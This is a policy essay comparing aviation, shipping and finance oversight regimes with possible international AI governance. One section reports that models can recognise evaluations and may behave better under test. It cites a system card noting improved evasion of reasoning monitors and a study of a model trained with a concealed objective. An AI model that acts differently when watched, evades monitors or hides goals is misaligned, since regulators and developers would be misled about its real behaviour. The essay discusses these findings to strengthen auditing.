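The committee had reserved 4 December for a vote on adoption, but it used the day to continue its ordinary meeting and finished with a three-page outline. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) quotes Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's Secretary-General, telling members that the outline "is not agreed text". It also cites a *Financial Times* report that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the framework.

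The outline is weaker than the 2025 draft. That draft had two sets of emissions limits, with different prices for exceeding each. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline begins with a single set, which would split into two at an unspecified date, and does not specify the new targets. The outline would also let companies meet their obligations by investing in decarbonisation projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. The rules would enter into force in 2029, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Negotiators meet again in April 2027, and the adjourned session could resume that October.

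Dominguez defended the decision not to hold a vote. According to Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, he argued that forcing a decision could make it harder to agree on the guidelines and certification arrangements that the rules would need. That is a reasonable concern for an organisation that relies on its members for enforcement. But it also means that a determined minority can obtain concessions by making a vote look harmful, even if it lacks the votes to win.

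The October 2025 session was also supposed to adopt a new emission control area in the North-East Atlantic, where ships must burn fuel with no more than 0.10 percent sulphur. Its adoption stalled because it was in the same package as the framework. Once separated, it passed at the spring 2026 session and will enter into force on 1 September 2027, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026). The same committee used the same treaty annex and tacit acceptance procedure for both rules, but they differed in how much they would cost and whom they would affect.

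Tacit acceptance shortens only the time between adoption and entry into force. Under MARPOL, that period is at least 16 months, with ten for objections and six more before the rule applies. The framework will take about six years to get from the 2023 climate strategy to its earliest possible start in 2029, with most of that time spent on bargaining. The European Union already has its own carbon rules for shipping, so the delay has left companies with the regional patchwork that a global rule was meant to prevent.

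### What AI's standard-setters have produced

International standards for AI already exist, though no treaty body writes them. The main source is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both are private organisations in which national delegations have equal votes. Companies do much of the work, decisions require consensus, and the standards are voluntary unless a government refers to them in law.

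ISO and IEC created the SC 42 committee in 2017. They published its standard on AI concepts and terminology in 2022, its guidance on risk management in early 2023, and ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, that December. Standards published in 2025 cover impact assessments and the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Agreeing on basic vocabulary took about five years, more than twice as long as ICAO usually needs for a standard, although the committee had to start from nothing.

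*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) found that standard-setters had concentrated on terminology and general management, with much less work on measuring and testing frontier models. This is partly because ISO and IEC respond to their members' proposals rather than setting their own agenda. Fort also criticises the pace of the work. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, although they can start earlier. Most of the standards are also behind a paywall, which hinders their spread.

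A company can follow ISO/IEC 42001 carefully and still release a dangerous model, because the standard covers how a company organises its work, not how capable or safe a particular system must be. A licensing regime would need the missing standards on which tests to run, how to run them, and which results should stop a release.

The AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study how to evaluate them, are closer to this work. In Seoul in May 2024, governments announced plans for an international network of institutes, which they launched in San Francisco that November. By then the American, British and Singaporean institutes had piloted a joint test of one of Meta's Llama models, partly to find out how differences in method affected the results. Further joint tests in 2025 covered performance in several languages and the behaviour of AI agents. At the end of that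 year the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The network ran a joint test within about six months of the Seoul announcement, which is very fast by the standards of ISO or ICAO. But joint tests create no obligations, and cooperation is easy to start among a small group of mostly friendly governments like the founding members, which did not include China.

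Fort compares three groupings that could write safety standards, rating them by judgement rather than measurement. She rates the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a group of like-minded governments, as quick to respond and expert but low on legitimacy. She gives SC 42, which has a broad membership, the opposite ratings, and places a group built around the United States and China between the two on speed and legitimacy. She assigns thresholds for frontier models to the like-minded group and incident response plans to the group that includes China. The most demanding standards would therefore come from a group that excludes China, a major developer state. Its absence makes the standards easier to write but less useful in a race.

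Nora von Ingersleben-Seip's *Competition and Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence Standard Setting* (2023) helps explain why some of this work is easy. She finds that American and Chinese experts cooperate on technical standards more readily than governments do on ethical ones. She compared bodies such as ISO with intergovernmental organisations by who takes part, what issue they discuss, and whether the "game" they are playing is one of coordination or conflict. She describes the empirical analysis as preliminary.

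Experts mostly handled the technical issues and governments mostly handled the ethical ones, so it is hard to tell from this comparison whether the people or the subject made cooperation easier. If the people matter most, an AI body should give as much as possible to expert panels. But handing contentious questions to a panel will not make them less contentious if the difficulty lies in the subject.

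The same governments, in the same IMO committee, adopted the North-East Atlantic rule but deadlocked over the Net-Zero Framework. This is partial evidence that the subject matters a great deal. ICAO's independent commissioners probably help too, but many of their standards cover matters on which every state already wants agreement.

### Does AI move too fast for treaty bodies?

Critics of treaty bodies argue that AI will always change faster than these bodies can make rules. ICAO takes about two years to adopt a standard, MARPOL amendments take effect at least 16 months after a vote, and SC 42 spent about five years on terminology. At that pace, developers would have replaced today's models several times before a rule written for them took effect.

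The European Union's AI Act contains a rule that aged before companies had to comply with it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs extra safeguards, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Negotiators settled on this threshold in December 2023, and it was meant to single out a few exceptional models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model known to have reached that scale. By June 2025, two months before the resulting duties began to apply, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models.

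The threshold can also miss models it should cover. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model with an eighth of the computation, or 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well below the threshold. Developers can also improve a model's results by using more computation when it runs, which a training threshold does not count. Raising the threshold would remove some unnecessary burdens but miss more of these models.

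One way to keep rules current is to write standards for outcomes rather than for particular techniques. The Net-Zero Framework, for example, limits emissions per unit of energy without prescribing a fuel. A comparable AI rule might forbid the release of a model that substantially helps a novice make a biological weapon, however much computation went into it. Such a rule could remain sensible for many years.

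An outcome rule goes out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, but outcomes are difficult to measure, and someone still has to keep the tests up to date. BIMCO reported that the IMO was still working on the guidelines for certifying a fuel's lifetime emissions when the framework came up for adoption. Measuring what an AI model can do is harder, because a test can miss a dangerous ability that the model has. According to Fort, the US standards agency NIST listed shared testing practices among the subjects ready for standardisation, but thought that techniques for explaining how models work needed more basic science first.

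Another way to keep rules current is to put the details in an annex that a smaller body can change. SOLAS and MARPOL keep their technical rules in annexes for this reason. The AI Act similarly allows the European Commission to amend the compute threshold as technology changes, without new legislation. An international AI treaty could state the duty to test frontier models in its main text and leave the definition of a frontier model to a technical committee.

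A body can also have a fast track for urgent problems. In February 2016 ICAO's Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft because of the risk of fire, and the ban took effect on 1 April, less than six weeks later. The Council could act quickly because the rule belonged in ICAO's technical instructions on dangerous goods, which it can amend without the full procedure for an annex. ICAO intended the ban to last until experts had written a performance standard for safer packaging, a slower task that it then expected to take until 2018.

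These replies considerably weaken the objection about speed as an argument against having a treaty body, though it remains a strong argument against writing a FLOP count into the main text of a treaty. An expert committee could approve a new test format or correct the way developers count computation within months. AI regulators could also impose a temporary restriction while they worked on a better rule, as ICAO did with batteries.

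Delegation has political limits, however. States let technical committees settle details because they do not expect those details to harm their interests much. A compute threshold determines which countries' developers are regulated, so governments would have reason to fight over it even inside a technical committee. An emergency ban on a valuable model would be even harder to agree on, especially if the state that hosts its developer had threatened to retaliate.

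Governments could reduce fights over updating the rules by agreeing on a formula in advance. For example, a treaty might cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest known training run. The threshold would be updated each year unless a third of the members objected, so members would not have to renegotiate the treaty each time the technology advanced. But like a chip register, the formula would work only if states reported accurately, and they might prefer to hide some training runs.

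## Auditing states and helping them comply

A government that accepts an international rule, either by voting for it or by not objecting, may still do little to apply it. ICAO and the IMO audit states to find such gaps.

### What ICAO's auditors ask

ICAO launched its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999 and had audited 187 of its 193 members by the start of 2025. The auditors put a standard list of questions to the national aviation authority. The edition they used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. The questions cover both law, such as whether inspectors have a right to see an airline's records, and practice, such as whether anyone follows up on the faults that inspectors find. Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements" of an oversight system.

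| Critical element | What the state must do | Average score, 2014 (%) | Average score, 2024 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Legislation | Pass an aviation law that lets officials oversee and enforce | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Regulations | Turn ICAO's standards into detailed national rules | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. State system | Set up an authority with enough staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified staff | Set qualifications for technical staff and train them | 48.5 | 63.2 |
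| 5. Guidance and tools | Give inspectors current manuals and equipment | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing | Check airlines, pilots and others before they operate | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance | Keep checking them afterwards | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolving safety issues | Make sure that known problems get fixed | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The averages cover 159 states. States are generally better at setting up a system than at running it. A ministry can borrow another country's aviation law, but it has to recruit, train and keep its own inspectors. Scores on the first five elements rose by an average of 9.6 points in ten years, while the last three rose by less than 4. In Western and Central Africa, the average score is 83 percent for legislation but only 36 percent for resolving safety issues.

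A state's overall score, which ICAO calls "effective implementation", is the percentage of applicable questions on which it satisfies the auditors. If 700 questions apply and the state satisfies the auditors on 490, it scores 70 percent. Every question counts equally, so a gap in the training records lowers the score as much as lacking the power to ground an airline. ICAO partly makes up for this with a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety.

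In July 2026 ICAO put the world average at 69 percent, up from about 62 percent in 2014. Scores vary widely. South Africa reached a preliminary 95.12 percent in April 2026, the eighth-highest score in the world according to Deneys. Nigeria rose from 70.12 percent in 2023 to 91.45 percent in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. New Zealand scored 70.05 percent in 2025, lower than in its previous audit, although the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026) says the auditors found no significant safety issues.

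The Nigerian and South African scores followed validation missions, in which ICAO checks whether a state has corrected earlier failings, so the score usually rises. New Zealand's score followed an ordinary audit, so the scores alone don't show that flying is more dangerous there than in Nigeria.

The most serious finding is a Significant Safety Concern. ICAO raises one when a state lets an airline or other operator keep using an approval without meeting the minimum requirements, which creates an immediate risk to international aviation. But ICAO says a concern does not necessarily indicate a particular safety deficiency. ICAO audits only governments, so its auditors know that nobody has checked the airline properly, but not whether its aircraft are dangerous. ICAO (2025) told its members that it had identified eleven concerns between 2022 and 2024. Nine remained open at the end of that period,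 in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

Anyone can look up a state's scores in the online viewer on ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* page. ICAO gives the full technical details of a safety concern to the state and to other member governments, which can use them to decide whose airlines to admit. It publishes less about its separate audits of aviation security. It reported 24 unresolved security concerns in 11 states at the end of 2024 without naming the states, presumably because a list of badly guarded airports would help attackers. An AI body would also have to choose whether to name a state publicly if it found that the state's regulator let developers store dangerous models carelessly.

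Audits are also infrequent. ICAO carried out 15 safety audits in 2025, according to its *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025*, and at that pace would need almost thirteen years to visit every member once. The programme's newsletter, *Insight* (2026), reports seven postponed audits that year, along with 2,862 new findings and only 985 closed ones. ICAO has urged states not to postpone without a compelling reason, but a reluctant government can still delay an audit without openly refusing it. The programme's new head wants to explore time limits on old results.

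### Help for the Kyrgyz Republic

In 2016 ICAO's auditors raised two Significant Safety Concerns in the Kyrgyz Republic, about how the aviation authority certified and supervised airlines. ICAO's *Another “No Country Left Behind” success* reports that ICAO's regional office agreed a plan with the government in response, and that experts made 11 visits between February 2017 and May 2019. Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States lent specialists to train inspectors and review their handbooks. Aviation schools in France, Britain and Singapore offered free places on their courses.

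The president of ICAO's Council also visited the prime minister to press the case. That probably mattered as much as the training, because an aviation authority cannot raise its own budget. The country changed its aviation laws, and the authority received more money and hired new inspectors. By May 2019 it had resolved both concerns, and its score had risen from 65.28 to 72.41 percent. The missions took 71 working days of the regional office's time, not counting the time of experts whom other states lent.

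ICAO said the next goal was to get Kyrgyz airlines off the European Union's Air Safety List, which had banned all of them since 2006. That took another seven years, and the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) announced the removal in June 2026. By then the Kyrgyz authority had suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, according to ch-aviation.

The case is good evidence that outside help can repair a weak regulator quite cheaply when its government cooperates, though only weak evidence that help works by itself, because the ban gave Kyrgyz officials a commercial reason to accept the help throughout. The long delay also suggests that the EU wanted much more than the two concerns resolved. A state that has fixed its worst failings can still fall short on more than a quarter of ICAO's questions.

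### Shipping's quieter audits

The IMO's Member State Audit Scheme, compulsory since 2016, examines how governments carry out their duties under the main shipping treaties, both for ships that fly their flag and for ships that visit their ports. Each member can expect an audit about once every seven years. The IMO calculates no score and tells outsiders much less than ICAO does. It issues summaries that combine the lessons of several audits without naming the states, and it publishes a state's full report only if that state agrees. Port inspectors therefore have to judge which flags to distrust from other evidence, such as how often ships under each flag fail inspections.

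The audits repeatedly find that governments are slow to write treaty amendments into national law and lax in supervising classification societies, the private organisations that survey ships on their behalf. The delays are partly a side effect of tacit acceptance, since officials may barely have noticed the amendments.

Aviation has a similar problem. ICAO found that a third of its members still struggle to set up procedures for updating their aviation rules in time. Only a little over 60 percent of audited states have an effective system for identifying where their practice differs from ICAO's standards. States have the right to declare these differences, but that right is of little use to other countries if a government does not know that its practice differs.

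Anonymity may make governments more candid with the auditors, and it probably made a compulsory scheme easier to accept. But it also removes most of the pressure that an embarrassing result would create, so anonymous audits mainly help states that want to improve.

### Do audits make transport safer?

Trager and colleagues cite a fall in airline accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried far more passengers by then. Flying did become safer, but this is weak evidence of ICAO's effect. Governments signed the Chicago Convention only in December 1944, and ICAO's audit programme began only in 1999. Jet engines, radar, flight simulators and devices that warn pilots of approaching ground all arrived in between. Almost every country belongs to ICAO, so there is no group of non-members to compare with its members.

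Accident counts also depend on who is counting. For 2025, ICAO reports 85 accidents, four of them fatal, while IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports 51, eight of them fatal. The totals also vary widely from year to year. ICAO (2025) counted 66 in 2023 and 95 in 2024. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash, of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad, killed 260 people, as the Flight Safety Foundation notes.

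ICAO has tried to show the effect of its audits by projecting the lowest fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999 forward as traffic grew, then comparing the projection with the actual number of accidents. The comparison assumes that aircraft and pilot training would have stopped improving in 1999 if nobody had audited governments. ICAO itself partly credits technology and other safety measures.

Repeat audits provide somewhat better evidence, though they measure how well regulators oversee safety rather than how many crashes occur. Over ten years, scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3, for an overall average gain of 4.9 points. ICAO sees this as a positive effect of the programme. But ICAO chooses which states to audit partly by risk, and a state that scored unusually badly once will tend to score better the next time even if little has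 changed. The large swings in both directions also suggest that the score is noisy, or that good oversight can decay within a few years.

Airline audits provide the nearest thing to a comparison group. IATA requires its members to pass a safety audit of their own operations. Members had 0.72 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 3.09, according to IATA figures republished by InTravelReport (2026). The audits may explain some of the gap, but members also tend to be larger and richer, and the audit keeps out airlines that were already unsafe. There would therefore be a gap even if the audit had not led any airline to improve.

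Fatal crashes are so rare that it is hard to test whether countries with better audit scores have fewer of them. At the 2025 rate of 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures, a country with 100,000 departures a year would average one fatal accident about every 90 years. If a bad regulator made flying there ten times as dangerous, the country would still average only one every nine years. Researchers can pool data from many countries over several decades, but wealth, terrain and the age of aircraft then vary along with the audit scores.

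The rarity of crashes is also the best argument for audits, because governments cannot wait for a crash to learn that a neighbour's regulator is failing. ICAO's audits find real weaknesses and have helped some states fix them, but the accident record cannot show how many crashes this has prevented.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator in a country that does well in audits can still make a terrible mistake. The United States has scored far above the world average in ICAO's audits. In March 2017 its regulator, the FAA, certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and regulators elsewhere accepted its judgement with limited checks of their own. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down repeatedly if a single sensor gave a false reading. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

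The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about the MCAS software in fragments, which made its implications hard to recognise. An ICAO auditor could have confirmed that the FAA had a certification procedure and qualified engineers to follow it, but auditing procedures would not have shown whether those engineers understood the software.

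Trust in the FAA's certification broke down within days of the second crash. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March, a day before the FAA did. European regulators then reviewed the design themselves and let the aircraft fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA. The roles in the DC-10 dispute were now reversed, with Europeans doubting an American certificate.

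When states recognise one another's certificates, they avoid much duplicated work, but an error by one regulator can then affect them all. Suppose three regulators each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a fault. If they check independently, all three will miss it one time in a thousand, but if two of them accept the first one's certificate, that rises to one in ten. Real regulators would be less independent, since they would all depend on the manufacturer's data, but a second review of the riskiest features would still catch some errors.

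The case for a second review is stronger for AI because governments could ground the 737 MAX, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the files needed to run it. Mutual recognition may be adequate for routine AI products, but it would be safer if at least two regulators tested each frontier model before release.

### What an auditor could check in an AI regulator

Most of ICAO's critical elements have a counterpart in AI. An auditor could read the law to see whether the regulator has the power to demand documents, test a model before release and block the release. Staffing is also easy to check, at least from records. Aviation authorities struggle to find enough qualified people, and AI regulators would have to recruit from the same small pool as companies that pay far more. The audit body would have this problem too. ICAO relies partly on experts lent by 31 states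 and the EU's aviation agency.

A regulator may have a legal right of access to models but not use it. An auditor could pick several models that the regulator had approved and check whether officials tested each one themselves or only read the company's report, and whether they had the final version and enough time. The auditor could also follow a sample of incidents from the first report to the fix. Resolving known problems is the weakest element in aviation, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI regulators to do better.

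Such sampling would help expose regulators that exist mainly on paper. ICAO has recently trained more than 110 auditors to assess how states oversee companies' safety management, and part of the course covered how to tell whether a process is meaningfully used or only formally in place. An AI body's auditors would need that skill from the start, because a government under pressure to join could pass a model law and open a small office without intending to obstruct its leading developer.

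ICAO's scoring formula would cause problems if an AI body copied it unchanged. The formula excludes questions that do not apply to a state, so a country with no frontier developers might answer a few dozen questions and score 95 percent. That would make membership easy for indifferent states, which is useful. But other governments could not tell from the score whether the country could cope if a developer moved there to escape stricter rules.

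Small states might never need a full regulator of their own. Trager and colleagues suggest that an international body could monitor companies directly, as a service to states that want it. In aviation, regional organisations carry out inspections and other tasks for several governments, and ICAO has begun to assess these organisations too. ICAO still holds each state responsible for the result and expects it to keep enough staff to deal with the organisation it has hired.

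An audit of a regulator would not reveal a model that a company or government had hidden from that regulator. Auditors would probably have no access to military systems, and rules protecting company secrets would limit what foreign auditors could see. Auditing as slowly as ICAO does would also be a serious defect, because a finding that a regulator was competent in 2026 would be little evidence of its competence in 2032, after its staff and the models they had to judge had changed many times.

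### The tests behind the paperwork

An aviation auditor can assume that engineers know how to measure whether a wing will bear its load. AI regulators have no comparable tests, and even a direct examination of one company's safety case can be inconclusive. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic. The company had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which its models would pursue aims their developers did not intend.

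METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Its conclusion may also not hold for the next model, which could be more capable.

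METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An auditor who relied on published documents would therefore have formed too favourable a view, as would a national regulator without the power to demand more. This is a good reason to make access to unpublished evidence one of the top priorities in any audit.

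Models can also recognise when someone is testing them. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. OpenAI's system card for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

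Unlike an aircraft, a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use, and the regulator would then record a pass. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its behaviour, but its good results are harder to interpret. An international auditor who checked the regulator's records would find a proper test, qualified testers and a satisfactory result, and could still be misled about how the model behaves in use.

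Auditors could partly get round this by testing the regulators' skill directly. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model and read its answers, failed. An international body could set national regulators the same kind of exercise every year, at far less cost than a full audit. But the exercise would test them only on flaws that researchers know how to plant, which may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training.

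## Market access as the penalty for non-compliance

Audits carry no penalty of their own, so any penalty has to come from states. They can refuse landing rights in aviation, entry to harbours in shipping, and access to large banks in finance, but an AI model is much harder to stop at a border than an airliner.

### Aviation ratings and bans

The FAA sorts foreign regulators into two categories. Category 1 means the country meets ICAO standards. When it downgraded Costa Rica, the FAA (2019) explained that Category 2 means a country lacks the laws it needs to oversee its airlines, or its regulator falls short in areas such as technical expertise, trained staff or record-keeping. The agency assesses only countries whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or share flight codes with American carriers.

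A Category 2 rating freezes a country's air services to the United States at their current level, as it did Mexico's, so an airline with no American routes cannot start any. The FAA downgraded Thailand in 2015, partly because its regulator had too few technical officers, and restored the top rating only in April 2025, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). Mexico regained its top rating in a little over two years. It had far more traffic at stake, which may be why it moved faster.

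The penalty also works only if the country has traffic to lose. When the FAA (2022) downgraded Russia in April 2022, the United States had already closed its airspace to Russian aircraft because of the invasion of Ukraine, so the new rating had little effect on Russia.

The European Union's Air Safety List is harsher, because a listed airline generally cannot fly to, from or over the EU. In June 2026 the list covered 154 airlines. Of these, 126 came from 16 countries whose authorities the EU considers unable to oversee airlines properly, according to the European Commission. The EU can also list a single airline, as it did that month with Air Express Algeria after its experts found shortcomings in the airline itself. Safety experts from the member states advise the Commission on each update, judging airlines against international standards, chiefly ICAO's.

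A country-wide ban punishes good airlines along with bad ones. This is unfair to a careful airline with a weak regulator, but it gives that airline a strong reason to press its government for reform. A ban can also lead a regulator to act against its own country's airlines, as when the Kyrgyz authority suspended five airlines' certificates to help get the EU ban lifted.

Passengers may add to the penalty. In a survey the European Commission published with the June update, only 8 percent of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline. But only 12 percent check the list before they fly, so listed airlines probably lose fewer bookings than the survey suggests.

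### Flags of convenience and port inspection

Shipping has a harder problem because a shipowner can choose its regulator. The flag state is responsible for a ship's safety certificates, and many states register ships whose owners live elsewhere. Owners choose these "flags of convenience" for low taxes, the freedom to hire cheaper foreign crews and, in the worst cases, lax supervision. Registries earn fees from every ship, and an owner can change flags without changing the ship or its route. A strict registry therefore risks losing customers to a lenient one, which creates a race to the bottom.

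Unlike flag states, port states earn no registration fees from a visiting ship, and their own coasts suffer if it sinks or leaks oil. Under port state control, their inspectors check foreign ships against international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions, and detain those with serious faults. Treaties such as MARPOL also bar port states from treating ships from non-member states more favourably, so a flag state cannot protect its ships by staying out of the treaty.

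In 1982, fourteen European countries agreed to coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, or Paris MoU, which now has 27 member countries. Inspectors record their results in a shared database called THETIS, so inspectors in Marseille can see that a ship failed an inspection in Rotterdam.

The Paris MoU also uses the database to grade flags. It compares detentions with inspections over three years for every flag with at least 30 inspections, and places each flag on a white, grey or black list. A flag's grade is part of the risk profile of every ship that flies it, so ships under a poorly graded flag get extra attention from inspectors. The Paris MoU uses the same formula to grade classification societies. These public grades partly make up for the secrecy of the IMO's own audits.

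In 2025, members carried out 16,474 inspections, detained ships 688 times and banned 19 ships from their ports, according to Human Rights at Sea. Paris MoU (2026) reports a detention rate of 4.18 percent for the year, up from 3.81 percent in 2023 but below the 4.25 percent of 2022. Fire safety was the largest source of faults. Because inspectors focus more on riskier ships, the rate probably overstates what share of ships in the region are substandard, and a rise could mean worse ships or better targeting.

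Comparing regions is harder still. The Black Sea group reported a detention rate of 9.07 percent for 2025, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*, but it seems to have divided detentions by the number of ships rather than the number of inspections. That gives a higher rate, because some ships are inspected more than once. In the Asia-Pacific region, inspectors made 35,546 inspections of 19,980 ships that year, almost 1.8 per ship, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. The Tokyo MoU, which coordinates those inspections, credits them with helping to eliminate substandard shipping, because casualties have fallen along with detentions. This is weak evidence, since better ships and navigation equipment would also lower both numbers.

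Port inspection has made lax flags less attractive, but registries still have an incentive to compete. The Paris MoU's committee acknowledged in May 2026 that port inspections cannot deal with risky ships that avoid its members' ports, according to Crew Mirror's *Paris MoU Targets Fraudulent Certificates in Maritime Sector*. The committee was also worried about the growing number of ships with fraudulent registrations and certificates. Such ships may have no genuine flag state to hold responsible.

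### The tanker rule that owners obeyed

Port inspectors can enforce a rule only if violations are still visible when the ship arrives. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell showed how much this matters by comparing two sets of rules against oil pollution from tankers.

After delivering their oil, tankers used to fill some cargo tanks with seawater as ballast, wash out the others, and pump the oily water into the sea. An average tanker could lose about 400 tons of oil per voyage this way, according to Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*. Under MARPOL, a tanker could leave no visible oil within 50 miles of the coast, release no more than 60 litres per mile farther out, and discharge no more than one fifteen-thousandth of its cargo capacity on a ballast voyage. For a 100,000-ton cargo, that is less than 7 tons.

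MARPOL also required tankers, depending on their size and age, to have separate tanks for ballast water, a system for washing cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater, or both.

| | Discharge limits | Equipment rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Careful procedures save about $17,000 of oil per voyage | Separate ballast tanks cost $5 million per tanker, plus $1,500 per voyage |
| Industry's position | Generally in favour | Opposed by most shipping states |
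| How violations come to light | Air and sea patrols, or suspiciously clean tanks at the next loading port | Inspection in any port, or during construction |
| Penalty | Prosecution, in some cases only by the flag state | Prosecution, or detention in port |

Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found "dramatically higher" compliance with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits, even though the discharge limits cost tanker owners less and had more industry support. Both sets of rules covered the same countries over the same period, and both gave the industry strong economic reasons to cheat, so he attributes the difference to the rules' design. The money saved under the discharge limits presumably went to the oil's owner, who often did not own the tanker.

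On every voyage, a captain had to decide whether to obey the discharge limits, usually with no witnesses nearby, whereas an owner decided about the equipment once, when ordering the ship. Any port inspector could later see whether the tanks were there. Detention was also quicker than a prosecution that might depend on the flag state's courts.

The comparison is unusually good evidence that checkable rules win compliance, but it does not show that they are easy to adopt. Most shipping states objected to the equipment rules and accepted them largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. It took a powerful state to get the rules into the treaty. Mitchell's earlier *Intentional Oil Pollution* (1993) describes how the United States had replaced Britain as the leading advocate of controls, with stronger preferences and far more power.

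### How the FATF penalises states through banks

Finance relies on similar pressure, though the FATF has no treaty behind its standards and no border inspectors. The G7 set it up, and in 2022 it had 39 members, including two regional organisations. Nine regional bodies spread its 40 Recommendations to most other countries, so more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them.

In a mutual evaluation, assessors grade a country on technical compliance and effectiveness. They first check whether its laws and regulations match each of the FATF's 40 Recommendations. They also judge how far its system achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as stopping criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. The effectiveness grade makes it harder for a country to pass just by copying another country's law.

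The FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on its grey list or, if the country does not cooperate, on its black list. It asks other countries to apply extra checks and countermeasures to business with blacklisted countries. In February 2021 the grey list had nineteen countries or territories and the black list had two, Iran and North Korea.

Banks create most of the penalty for grey-listing, which carries no formal restrictions on transactions. A bank in a small country usually makes payments abroad through an account at a larger foreign bank, known as a correspondent bank. If the country is grey-listed, the correspondent may have to check the smaller bank's payments more carefully. It may then decide that a small market isn't worth the expense or the risk of a fine, and close the account, a practice called de-risking. Investors may also use the list as a quick guide to which countries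 to avoid.

The damage is hard to measure because grey-listed countries already have weak financial controls and may be losing investment for other reasons. In an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to separate the effect of listing from these other causes. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which had been on the list.

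They had 2,842 possible control variables, including exchange rates, reserves, credit ratings, American interest rates and combinations of these. An ordinary regression cannot handle so many, so they used lasso, a technique that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find predictors of capital inflows and again to find predictors of grey-listing. Then they estimated the effect of grey-listing while controlling for every variable selected in either run. This guards against omitting a variable that affects both grey-listing and capital inflows, provided it is in the data.

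They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5 percent. For a country that produces $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter, that means about $760 million less foreign capital each quarter around the time of listing. The estimate fell to 4.8 percent when they counted only one quarter on either side of the announcement instead of three. Grey-listing accounted for just 0.7 percent of their observations, so the estimate is based on relatively few events.

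A newer study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), found a much smaller effect, with bank and capital inflows falling by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million in the same example. The study was designed to isolate the effect of formal listing from adjustments that banks had already made during the evaluation, so the two estimates don't directly contradict each other. It also found that inflows recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

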